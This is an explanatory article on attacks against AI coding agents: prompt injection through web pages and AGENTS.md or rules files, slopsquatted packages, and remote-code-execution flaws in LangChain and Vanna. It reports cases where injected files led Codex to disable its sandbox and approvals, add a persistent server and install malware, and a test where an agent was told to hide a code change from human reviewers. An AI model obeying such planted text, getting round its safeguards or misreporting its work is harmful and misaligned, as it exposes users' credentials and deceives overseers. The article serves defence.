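# How prompt injection and hallucinated package names turn an AI coding agent into an attacker inside infrastructure

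## How a coding agent comes to run an attacker's code

An AI coding agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to read files, fetch web pages and run shell commands. Developers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, run tests, install libraries and prepare releases. The agent often runs on the developer's computer under the developer's account, and strangers write much of the text it reads.

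Two kinds of attack exploit that arrangement. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that reaches the model, and the model follows them as though they came from the developer. Slopsquatting exploits the fact that language models sometimes make up the names of software packages. An attacker registers one of these names and waits for an agent to install the package. Either way, the attacker's program runs on a laptop, in a build pipeline or on a server.

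### One turn of the loop

A coding agent consists of a model, which only produces text, and an ordinary program around it called the harness. The harness sends text to the model and carries out the commands the model returns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's command-line agent does this.

Suppose a developer types a request to fix a failing test. The harness builds an input for the model that starts with the system prompt (the product maker's standing instructions) and definitions of the tools the model may call. The input continues with a description of the agent's permissions, any instructions collected from the user's files, and a note on the current folder, and it ends with the developer's request. Software converts all of this into tokens, which are integers that index the model's vocabulary, and the model continues the sequence with new tokens.

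If those new tokens form an answer to the developer, the turn ends. If they form a tool call, such as a request to run the test suite, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in a single turn.

Everything the agent reads goes into the same growing text as the developer's request. A file the agent opened at the third step is still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the harness summarizes it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation, so a developer's warning at the start of a session can disappear before the session ends.

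Whether a person sees each command before it runs depends on the agent's permission mode. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

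Each item in the prompt carries a role, which indicates how much weight the item should have. In OpenAI's interface, the roles from highest to lowest are system, developer, user and assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software turns a list of messages into one token sequence and marks the speakers with special control tokens. Training teaches a model to respond to those markers, but unlike with access rights, nothing outside the model checks that it does. A sentence from a web page can influence the next token just as a sentence from the developer can. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when its role marker identifies a different speaker.

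In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions. This matters most when the system belongs to someone else, such as a public website that runs model-written code on its server. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in content that the agent reads while it works. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) lists hiding places that include web pages, PDFs, code comments, README files and package metadata. A coding agent routinely reads most of these, so the attacker needs no access to the agent or the machine it runs on.

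The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A vulnerable website pastes a visitor's input, such as a surname, into a command written in SQL, the database language. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database may execute it as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database never interprets the surname as a command, whatever characters it contains.

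Language models have no such gap to fill. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put outside text between tags, train the model to prefer real instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. He regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and other text that the model itself does not make, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

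Experiments on earlier models support this. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models that were then state of the art and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Rewording the prompt, optimising it automatically and training the model further all failed to separate the two reliably while keeping the model useful.

A change to the architecture might do better. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model), so that the same word has a different embedding depending on whether it arrives as an instruction or as data. Models built this way scored better on separating the two, even without special safety training. This still falls short of the separation a parameterised query provides, because the model must learn to use the difference and could fail to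 do so on an untested input.

### Installing a package runs code, and importing it runs more

The model's output becomes dangerous when the harness executes it. One of the most common commands a coding agent issues is to install a package from a registry, a public store of code such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A single command fetches the package, the packages it depends on, and their dependencies in turn.

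Some packages include install scripts, which run during installation, before anyone has used the package. For years npm ran them automatically. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) points out that npm did this for every direct and indirect dependency, although very few packages need install scripts, mostly those that must compile C or C++ code. When an attacker compromised axios, a JavaScript library, a poisoned release pulled in a second package, whose install script placed a remote-access program on the machine.

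That default has now changed. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm 12, released in July, runs no install scripts from dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them. Two other installers, pnpm and Bun, had already made the same change. Users still on npm 11 get warnings at most. However, GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes a command that approves a package's scripts and records the approval in a file inside the project. An agent with a shell and write access to the project can run that command as easily as a developer can.

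Python's standard installer, pip, can install a package from a wheel, which is a prebuilt archive that pip unpacks, or from a source distribution, which pip must build first. According to pip's *Build System Interface*, pip builds it by calling a "build backend" that the package can specify, so the package's author can influence what code runs. pip's documentation calls the build environment isolated, but the isolation only separates the libraries needed for building from the user's other libraries. The build can still access the user's files.

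Installing a Python wheel runs no code from that wheel, according to Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks*. But a single dependency that exists only in source form, however deep in the tree, is enough to make the installation run package code. This is presumably why pip's *Secure installs* recommends refusing source distributions altogether. It states that a default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions".

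A malicious library can run its code even if installing it runs none. A Python program imports a library to use it, and the first import of a module executes the statements in it, according to Python's *Modules*. An agent that has just installed a library will normally run the program or its tests next, and the malicious code runs when they import the library.

The name in the import line can also differ from the name on the registry. For example, developers install the image-processing library Pillow as `Pillow` but load it with `import PIL`, because Pillow began as a fork of an older library called PIL and kept the import name to make switching easy. PyPI doesn't require the two names to be related. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* therefore warns against installing a package just because its name matches an unfamiliar import, since it may be the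 wrong package or even a malicious one. People made this mistake long before coding agents existed. A model that invents a package name adds a further risk, because no genuine package has that name and whoever registers it first controls what gets installed.

### What the command inherits

When one program starts another, the operating system normally runs the second under the same user account as the first. The developer starts the agent, the agent starts the installer, and the installer starts the package's script, which therefore has the developer's rights. Anthropic's description of what Claude Code can reach is blunt: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Without further limits, the same holds for an attacker's script at the end of that chain. It can typically use:

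- the developer's files, including source code and the `.env` files in which many projects keep passwords;
- SSH keys, which are files that let their holder log in to servers without a password;
- cloud credentials, with which a program can read stored data or start and delete machines in the company's account;
- repository tokens, which can allow a program to change a project's code or publish a new version of a package, and so pass the attack on to other people;
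- the machine's position in the network, since internal databases and services often accept connections from inside a company that they would refuse from outside.

In some of the attacks that Huang and colleagues describe, the attacker tries to make an agent hand over SSH keys, `.env` files and API keys (the passwords that programs use with online services). On a CI runner, the machine that automatically builds and tests a project, the attacker may also get the secrets needed to publish the software. The damage is difficult to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can reverse an unwanted edit, but no such copy exists for actions on remote systems, and nobody can recall a key that has already left the machine.

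Security researchers call a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the company lost its billing information.

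Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having one permission from the system and another from the user, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would then use the user's own token to write the user's output.

A coding agent is easier to trick than the compiler because the attacker can use ordinary prose and doesn't need to know precise file names. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that a designer should assume an attacker can do anything the model's tools can do. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A coding agent breaks that rule if it reads a stranger's web page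 and keeps access to the developer's shell.

### Two routes to one command

In a hypothetical case that combines the two attacks, a developer asks an agent to add a button that exports invoices as PDF files. An attacker has already published a malicious package, P, on a public registry.

On the first route, the agent searches for documentation and opens a page that the attacker has edited to include an instruction that AI tools must install P before continuing. This instruction becomes part of the model's prompt, and the model outputs a command to install P.

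In the second case, every page the agent opens is legitimate. The model writes the export code from patterns in its training and emits a command to install P, because P is a plausible name for a library of this kind. No package had that name when models began producing it. The attacker noticed that models kept producing the name and registered it.

| | Indirect prompt injection | Hallucinated name |
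|---|---|---|
| What the attacker prepares | A web page and package P | Package P |
| Hostile text in the prompt | Yes | None |
| Why the model names P | The page told it to | P sounded right |
| Command that the harness runs | Install P | Install P |
| Rights of P's code | The developer's | The developer's |

A filter that looks for hostile instructions might catch a prompt injection, but when the agent hallucinates a package name, there are no such instructions to find before the installation begins. Checking the package itself could help in both cases if someone has already recognised it as malicious. Once the install command starts, the operating system has no basis for treating the two cases differently.

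A sandbox acts at that later point. It is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a process can read, write and contact, whatever the model outputs. If the limits exclude the folder that holds the SSH keys, P's attempt to open them fails on both routes. A sentence in the system prompt forbidding the agent to touch the keys can't block access in this way, because it only adds tokens to the model's input, and P's code doesn't read the system prompt. Many sandboxes also include egress control, which restricts the outside addresses that a process may contact and can stop stolen data from leaving. The protection depends on the rules and on which processes they cover. The sandbox that Bolin describes for Codex applies only to the agent's own shell tool, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox also doesn't check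 whether code is malicious, so P still runs and can use any file or connection that the rules leave open.

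## User questions that ran code on the server: LangChain and Vanna

The simplest of these attacks is a direct prompt injection against an application that runs whatever code its model writes in reply to a user. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a catalogue of risks for companies and public authorities, gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems stated in ordinary language. The model writes a program for each problem, and the website runs it. A user who gets the model to write a different program might encrypt the website's database or read its contents. Security researchers call this remote code execution, which means running code of one's choice on someone else's machine.

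### LangChain's maths chain

In early 2023 a developer could build such a website with a few lines of code using LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to other software. LangChain included ready-made "chains" that put a user's text into a prompt, sent it to a model and acted on the output. One of them, LLMMathChain, made up for language models' poor arithmetic. If a user asked for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers, the chain prompted the model for Python code to compute it. The chain then ran the code with `exec`, a built-in Python function that executes text as a program, and returned the result to the user.

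This was safe only if the prompt template kept the model to mathematics. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes how the company's security testers got around the template by ordering the model to reproduce some code instead of asking it a maths question. The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, complied, and the chain ran the code, which displayed the contents of a file on the machine. Because the user had in effect written the program, NVIDIA advises developers to treat all model output as if it were written by whoever supplied text for the prompt.

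MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, confirms the mechanism. It gives a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs no account and no help from another user. The entry covers releases through 0.0.131, presumably the newest when it was published on 5 April 2023, while NVIDIA dates the fix to 0.0.141. LangChain's maintainers already knew about the problem, which had been reported publicly on 30 January and twice more in February. NVIDIA requested the catalogue entry at the end of March because it saw no immediate mitigation.

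The maintainers replaced `exec` with a narrower tool. A copy of the chain's later code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face imports numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. But numexpr passed its input unchecked to `eval`, another built-in function that runs text as Python. According to Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631*, an attacker could therefore use a crafted expression to execute code through the maths chain again. The numexpr developers changed the library to reject expressions containing certain characters. LangChain's patch made numexpr an optional dependency, according to the advisory in CIRCL's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023).

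On 31 July 2023, LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved all components that had raised CVEs (entries in the vulnerability catalogue) to a separate package, `langchain_experimental`, so developers who installed the main library would no longer get them. The move didn't put the code in a sandbox, and anyone who installed the second package took on the same risk. The package's description, which appears in Socket's *LangChain Experimental*, warns that parts of it may be dangerous outside a sandboxed environment. Researchers kept finding flaws in the package. Safety's *langchain-experimental* lists a symbolic maths chain that passed untrusted input to a function built on `eval`, and a way around an earlier fix.

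### Vanna's charts

Vanna is a Python library that lets people question a database in plain language. JFrog, a software security company, looked into it in 2024 because it expected to find a way to inject database commands. It found a more serious problem in the feature that draws charts. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) traces a question through the library:

1. The model receives the user's question and writes a database query in SQL.
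2. Vanna runs the query and gets a table of results.
3. Vanna sends the model a second prompt with the question, the query and a description of the table, and asks for Python code that draws a chart.
4. Vanna passes this code to `exec`.

JFrog's researchers first told the model to disregard its instructions, but it replied in prose, and the database rejected the reply because it wasn't SQL. They then got the model to write a valid query with an instruction inside it. The database ran the query, and Vanna copied the query's text into the second prompt. The model then followed the instruction and added the researchers' Python to the charting code.

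Vanna's standing instructions told the model to produce a valid query in the first step and only Python code in the third. The attack did not violate either instruction, because both described the format of the output and malicious code can have the right format.

The official record, NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, gives the same account and adds that charting was on by default, so a company could expose a Python interpreter to its users without choosing to offer charts. JFrog's advisory, *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024), credits Natan Nehorai with the discovery and scores the flaw 8.1. Security researcher Tong Liu had independently found the same flaw, which received a second number, CVE-2024-5826. OSV's advisory for that number, *vanna vulnerable to remote code execution caused by prompt injection* (2026), gives the root cause as "the lack of a sandbox when executing LLM-generated code".

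Vanna's maintainer responded with a *Hardening Guide*, which says the default settings are for getting a personal prototype running quickly. Developers who open the charting function to end users "should use a sandboxed environment". They can instead override the function to return an empty string, and Vanna will draw a standard chart without asking the model for code. The guide also recommends a read-only database account. That would limit the damage from a malicious query, but it wouldn't have stopped JFrog's attack, because the injected Python ran in the application, not the database.

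Either of the first two measures would have contained or removed the flaw, but the advice protects only those who act on it. The `exec` call stayed in the library, and Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package, versions [0,]* (2024) reported that no fixed version existed. LangChain's maintainers changed how their software handled the model's output, though imperfectly at first, whereas Vanna's left that decision to each company that used the library.

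### A survey of 51 applications

Neither record documents a criminal attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation for the LangChain flaw and noted only a proof of concept for Vanna, according to GCVE (2024). The best evidence that outsiders could exploit such flaws in working applications comes from *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which began with 11 frameworks, the libraries from which developers build applications. The researchers traced the code backwards from dangerous functions such as `exec` to the functions that application developers call. They found 51 paths, checked them by hand and identified 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

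The team then looked for applications that might have inherited the flaws. It searched GitHub for projects that called six of the vulnerable functions, and searched app directories and social media for products with similar descriptions. After discarding those it couldn't test, it had 24 applications with public source code and 27 without.

Testing the applications was unusually difficult because a language model can produce a plausible result for a program it never ran. The researchers therefore asked for answers that a model was unlikely to produce without running code, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. Twenty applications passed this test. The researchers then tried to run simple system commands, contact an outside machine, and finally take lasting control of the server.

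| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Attacker's code ran | 16 |
| Attacker could inject database commands only | 1 |
| Application crashed or didn't work properly | 13 |
| Application couldn't execute code | 10 |
| Application restricted what users could type | 3 |
| Application ran generated code in the user's browser | 2 |
| Attack failed for an unidentified reason | 6 |

The attacker could take full control of the server in 14 of the 16 cases, and in four of those could also become its administrator. The overall success rate of one in three can't be applied to AI applications in general, because Liu and colleagues chose ones they suspected of being vulnerable. However, 23 of the 34 failures involved applications that were broken or couldn't execute code. The attack succeeded against 17 of the other 28.

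Of the 24 applications with public source code, 14 were exploitable, compared with 3 of the 27 closed-source applications. The researchers attribute the difference to source code making attacks easier. Part of it probably comes from the sampling, because 9 of the closed-source applications couldn't execute code at all.

Seven of the 16 applications in the survey ran the attacker's code on a plain request. Another seven did so once the researchers added text to override the system prompt or the model's safety training. The last two restricted the code itself, so the researchers had to disguise what it did. The developers of PandasAI, a library for analysing data, had written a long prompt template to explain the task, but it also often led the model to overlook a short malicious request. They had also built a filter that allowed generated code to use only certain keywords and functions. The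 researchers bypassed both obstacles together.

NVIDIA took a similar view of such filters in later guidance. It said developers should sanitize generated code where they can, but that bypasses will remain because it is so hard to constrain what a model may write. It rates the risk as high when the code runs alongside the application, medium when it runs in a container next to the application, and low when it runs in a separate environment.

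### One customer's code and everyone else's data

Customers of a hosted service are not normally allowed to run code on its server. If the service runs model-written code there without isolation, any customer can use the model to run code with the permissions of the application, which handles every customer's data. A developer who gets a coding agent to run a harmful command on their own laptop gains no such access, because they could have typed the command themselves.

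Liu and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on a real application they had installed on their own machine. Once they could execute code, they rewrote the application's main file. One change replaced the answers other users received, and another recorded each user's OpenAI API key and sent it to the attacker. The application otherwise worked as before, so a victim would have had no reason to suspect anything. Tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules usually affects only the attacker's own conversation, but these changes affected everyone who used the application afterwards.

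An operator can't tell from a registration form who intends to do this, and one such customer is enough for an attack. Suppose each customer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile. The chance that a service with n customers has at least one hostile customer is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 100 customers and over 99% for 50,000. An attacker needs little more than ordinary prose and can try again if the model refuses. The operator therefore has to design the service as though some users are hostile.

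The operator has to keep each customer's code away from other customers' files and from the operator's own keys. One way is to run the code on the customer's own computer, as the two applications in the survey did with Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a web browser. NVIDIA describes the same arrangement, in which the browser's sandbox keeps malicious code away from the server and other users. Liu and colleagues observed that the first load is slow and the choice of Python libraries is limited.

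Large services now routinely isolate generated code. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* shows ChatGPT turning a maths question into Python, much as LLMMathChain did, but describes such code as running in a sandbox. Attackers then target the sandbox itself. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, had to fix a flaw that let code escape its sandbox in October 2024. According to vArmor's *harden the AI application development platform*, an attacker could inject commands through one input field and gain administrator rights in the surrounding container. With further vulnerabilities, the attacker could then reach the host machine, which put the whole platform and its users at risk.

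Companies can still install software that contains the older flaw. In March 2026, *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution* (Goku, 2026) reported that Vanna was still passing model-written charting code to `exec`. The report describes a weakness in the library, not an attack on a live service. *CVE-2026-4511* (INCIBE, 2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, places the call in a folder named `legacy` and records that the vendor did not respond. It scores the flaw 6.3 on the older severity scale and 2.1, or "low", on the newest. Two years earlier, JFrog had scored what appears to be the same flaw 8.1, and Liu and colleagues list it at 9.8. Because the new scores are lower, a company that patches only high-scoring vulnerabilities might now leave this one unpatched.

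## Instruction files that coding agents obey: the AGENTS.md found in a Downloads folder

In the attacks on LangChain and Vanna, the attacker typed the hostile instructions. In an indirect injection, an outsider has to get them into something the agent reads, and an instruction file suits this well. Developers use this text file to tell an agent how to work in a particular folder, such as which tools to use and how to run the tests. Codex, the code editor Cursor and other products share the `AGENTS.md` format. Claude Code has its own file, `CLAUDE.md`, but since September 2026 it has also read `AGENTS.md` in folders without a `CLAUDE.md`, as Cornelißen reports in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

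A coding agent reads the instruction file when a session starts, whereas it may never open a particular web page or code comment. Developers also want the agent to do what the file says. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents treat these files as trusted context by design.

ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* summarises a case from the security company Check Point that suggests how strongly these files influence an agent. Claude Code at first refused to help an intruder who broke into nine Mexican government agencies. The intruder then put instructions for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses) into `CLAUDE.md`, and every later session adopted them. The intruder wrote the file for their own agent, and to attack someone else's they would have needed a way to get it into that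 person's folder.

### A file that nobody could account for

Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents on company computers. On 22 October 2026 its researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet published *Markdown Is the New Executable*, which begins with an alert from a customer's machine. A coding agent had tried to install `function-color`, a malicious npm package, and the firm's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

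Security researchers already knew of the package, which belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Blocking it was routine, but the researchers wanted to know why the agent had requested it. They found that the agent was working in the Downloads folder and following an `AGENTS.md` file there, though nobody knew how the file had got into the folder. It looked like ordinary engineering notes, with the instruction to install the package near the end.

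It is unclear how much harm the package would have done. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the campaign delivers malware to Windows computers, yet the file launched the installation through a macOS feature. By 26 October npm had replaced the malicious versions with a placeholder.

The firm observed the file and the attempted installation, but it inferred how the file arrived. In the subtitle of its post, the firm nevertheless states as fact that attackers are dropping agent instructions into Downloads folders from the web. According to David, the firm told the news site BleepingComputer that it couldn't determine how the file had arrived. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers are assuming it came from a website.

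A demonstration web page saves a file to the visitor's Downloads folder without the visitor clicking a download link. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), the file arrives when the visitor leaves the page. The page chooses the file's name and contents. A website could therefore have planted the AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, but the customer might also have saved it along with other files or unpacked it from an archive, or another program might have written it.

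When BleepingComputer tested a harmless version of the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a download notification, while Brave asked first. Forever Security calls the download silent, which is too strong if a person is at the screen but fits better when an agent is browsing by itself and nobody sees the notification. The firm says about a quarter of the agent sessions it monitors open a real browser.

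### Why the operating system gives no warning

Web pages could save files to Downloads long before coding agents existed. This became much less dangerous once operating systems required the user's approval to run downloaded programs. The check happens when someone tries to start the program.

The agent reads `AGENTS.md` without running it as a program, so there is no reason for the operating system to block this. Later the agent runs a command to install a package, which is routine on a developer's computer. The user approved the agent long ago, so neither step launches an unfamiliar program. Only the model connects the two steps, by turning a sentence in the file into a command.

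A warning on every downloaded text file would be useless, because nearly all of them are harmless when a person reads them. The danger of a downloaded AGENTS.md depends on which program reads it and what that program is allowed to do.

### Tests on Codex and Claude Code

Forever Security first ran the customer's file, unchanged, against Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* gives the fullest account of the results. Codex ignores an `AGENTS.md` unless it trusts the folder, but it already trusts Downloads if the user has worked there before. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it a task, it changed its own settings and installed the package before starting the task.

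The researchers report that Codex ran the malware or a harmless stand-in in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these used the stand-in, which opened a calculator, and they ran the real package only once. They think the file's length (13 KB) and mundane tone made Codex more likely to comply, because it refuses a short request to install a package.

The change to the settings does more lasting damage than the single installation. It added what the file called a "project tools" server, a small program that Codex launches whenever it starts. Codex stores this setting in the user's home folder, so it runs the attacker's command in every session, whichever project the user opens. An instruction file affects only sessions in its own folder, but deleting `AGENTS.md` or staying out of Downloads doesn't remove the new setting.

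The 90% success rate looks surprising given OpenAI's documentation. A March 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Codex* states that the agent runs without network access by default and that a sandbox typically confines it to the current workspace. The settings file is outside Downloads and the package is on the internet, so a default session should have stopped at both steps or asked the user. But the planted file contained ways around these limits. According to David, it had Codex launch the installation so that it ran outside Codex's control, and start a second session with approvals and the sandbox switched off. Help Net Security doesn't report which approval settings the researchers used, so the success rate may not hold for a default installation. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* also cautions that success depends on configuration and permissions.

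For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a `CLAUDE.md` inspired by the attacker's file but with a different goal. They found Claude much harder to fool. In the file, they instructed the agent to save a small settings change, which they presented as a company's internal gateway. With that change, Claude Code sends its requests to a server the attacker chooses instead of to Anthropic. Each request carries the user's login token, which keeps the user signed in. When the researchers replayed a captured token to Anthropic's service, it treated them as the victim, so they had taken over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

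Claude Code made the settings change in about half of the tests. The next time it starts in that folder, the attacker's server can pose as the model and send commands, which Claude Code runs. The researchers also tried to get commands to run in the first session by having Claude Code start a helper agent that would immediately connect through the attacker's server. This worked in about a fifth of tests. Mynavi News and the French technology site Clubic both report that the attacker's code ran in 50% of tests, but Help Net Security's more detailed account gives that figure for the settings change.

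Neither Help Net Security nor Mynavi News gives the number of trials or the model versions, so the percentages are hard to use. If an attack succeeds in 9 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 60% to 98%. If it succeeds in 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%. A rate measured on an older model might also be a poor guide to the model a developer is running. Readers can't use the two rates to rank the products either, because the researchers used different files and asked for different actions.

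Cornelißen notes that the firm's post is also an advertisement and that nobody has independently checked its figures. This matters most for its claims about how many people are at risk. The firm says about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, and Clubic adds that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. But the customers are companies, and a company might count even if only one employee did this once. Companies that pay to have their agents monitored probably also use agents more than most. The post's summary for managers describes everyone who uses both an assistant and a browser as exposed, but the attack works only if someone starts an agent in the folder containing the file. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people start agents in Downloads to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded.

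### The 314 payloads of *Your AI, My Shell*

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) is a controlled study that reports trial counts and versions. The researchers, a different team from the one that surveyed 51 applications, tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding products that can run commands. They assumed that the developer had downloaded a "rules file", Cursor's form of instruction file, from the internet, as developers often do. The public collection they took their examples from had over 33,000 stars on GitHub. People share skill files, which hold reusable instructions for a kind of task, in much the same way.

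The researchers chose five rules files for different kinds of work, including a C++ program, a Chrome extension and a Python website, and paired each with a real open-source project. They based the attacks on Atomic Red Team, a public library of commands that companies use to test their security software. This gave them 314 payloads covering 70 known techniques, from listing a computer's settings to creating new user accounts. They rewrote any description that gave away a hostile purpose. Most payloads described only the result the attacker wanted, so the agent had to write the command.

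For each test, a script opened the editor with one payload in the rules file and asked the agent to refactor the project (tidy its code without changing what it does) according to the rules. For up to three minutes, the script recorded every command the agent ran. The editors had permission to run commands without asking for approval.

It was hard to decide whether an attack had worked, because an agent can achieve the same result with different commands. The researchers' software broke the expected command and the recorded ones into parts and treated equivalent tools as the same. It counted an attack as successful if at least 20% of the expected parts appeared, or if any matching part went beyond routine preparation such as creating a folder. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the agent didn't finish it. The researchers argue that a partly executed attack can still do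 damage and already shows that the attacker controls the agent.

Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 339 results by hand. The software had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, and 89.6% of those attacks had fully carried out the intended action. The highest success rate in the study was 84.1%, or 264 of 314 payloads. Counting only attacks that fully carried out the intended action would probably lower it to around 75%.

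That maximum comes from Cursor's Auto mode, in which the editor chooses the model. Across the five projects its rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. The researchers then compared editors and models on a single project, written in TypeScript:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen by the editor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
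| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini was easier to hijack than the other model in Cursor but harder in Copilot. Its hijack rate differed by almost 36 percentage points between the two editors, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. The study ran each test once, but with 314 payloads per row, chance can't explain that gap.

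Success also depended on the attacker's goal. In Auto mode, payloads that explored the machine worked 91.1% of the time, those that went after passwords and keys 68.2%, and those that sent data out 55.6%, though there were only nine payloads in this last group. An attacker who needs several such steps in a row would succeed less often than the headline figure.

In a smaller experiment with 20 payloads, the attack worked 15 to 19 times out of 20 however the developer worded the request, even when the request was for something else and didn't mention the rules file. The attacker's wording mattered much more. When the researchers removed most of the text that presented the command as a required part of the job, the attack worked once or not at all. Similarly, the long, dull document in the Downloads folder worked on Codex where a bare request failed.

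These figures come from 2025 tests of Cursor 1.2.2 and Visual Studio Code 1.102 with models from that spring, and later benchmarks cover newer agents. The study still complements the Downloads case because it tested hundreds of different payloads, while the Codex figure of over 90% comes from one file and its harmless variant.

### Who is responsible for trusting a folder

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. The firm says an agent that follows the `AGENTS.md` in its folder works as its makers intended, just as a browser does when it displays a phishing page. On this view, users are responsible for starting agents only in folders whose contents they trust.

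This is the firm's account, and it is easy to mistake for the vendors' own. Clubic, for example, credits both companies with the advice to start agents in project folders and keep approvals on, while Help Net Security attributes that advice to the researchers. OpenAI did respond to a related report from NVIDIA, whose security testers had built a malicious code library for a simulated project. When Codex prepared the project, the library wrote an `AGENTS.md` file with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary for human reviewers. OpenAI concluded that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library.

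This answer is reasonable for NVIDIA's scenario. As NVIDIA acknowledges, the malicious library was already running code before it wrote the file, and it could have done plenty of harm without an agent. But the answer doesn't apply to a file in Downloads, because a website that saves a text file there can't run anything on the machine unless an agent obeys the file.

Anthropic has treated some attacks through project files as flaws and fixed them. ETN describes several that Check Point found in Claude Code. A hidden entry in a project's settings file could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project, and another flaw let an attacker route a developer's session through a hostile server and capture login details. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) counts three patches for attacks of this kind in six months. In the Downloads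 test, Claude Code also sent its traffic to a hostile server, but there the model changed the setting itself after reading persuasive text. A vendor can call the routing flaw a bug and the Downloads result intended behaviour, although the victim loses the same login token in both cases.

The case for holding users responsible is strongest when they open a stranger's project, but even then they may struggle to spot an attack. Google Cloud describes a folder, named as a coding challenge, with a malicious configuration file that made the user's editor download and run an attacker's code when the user opened the folder. An analyst at Mandiant, Google Cloud's security arm, confirmed that the file was malicious. Security products had failed to detect it for several days, so a developer could hardly have been expected to spot it.

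The Downloads folder is a harder case because its contents change after the user has decided to trust it. Codex trusts the folder once someone has worked there, and a web page can later add an `AGENTS.md`. Reading every instruction file before each session would help, but this one was 13 KB of plausible engineering advice.

Developers can't follow the advice to open only trusted folders when they want an agent to review suspicious code. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute showed that text spread across an open-source library could get Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program while they were checking the library for security problems. The researchers put a suggestion in the README, the introductory page found in almost every project, and used no instruction or settings files. According to The Hacker News, a README doesn't trigger Claude Code's question about trusting the folder.

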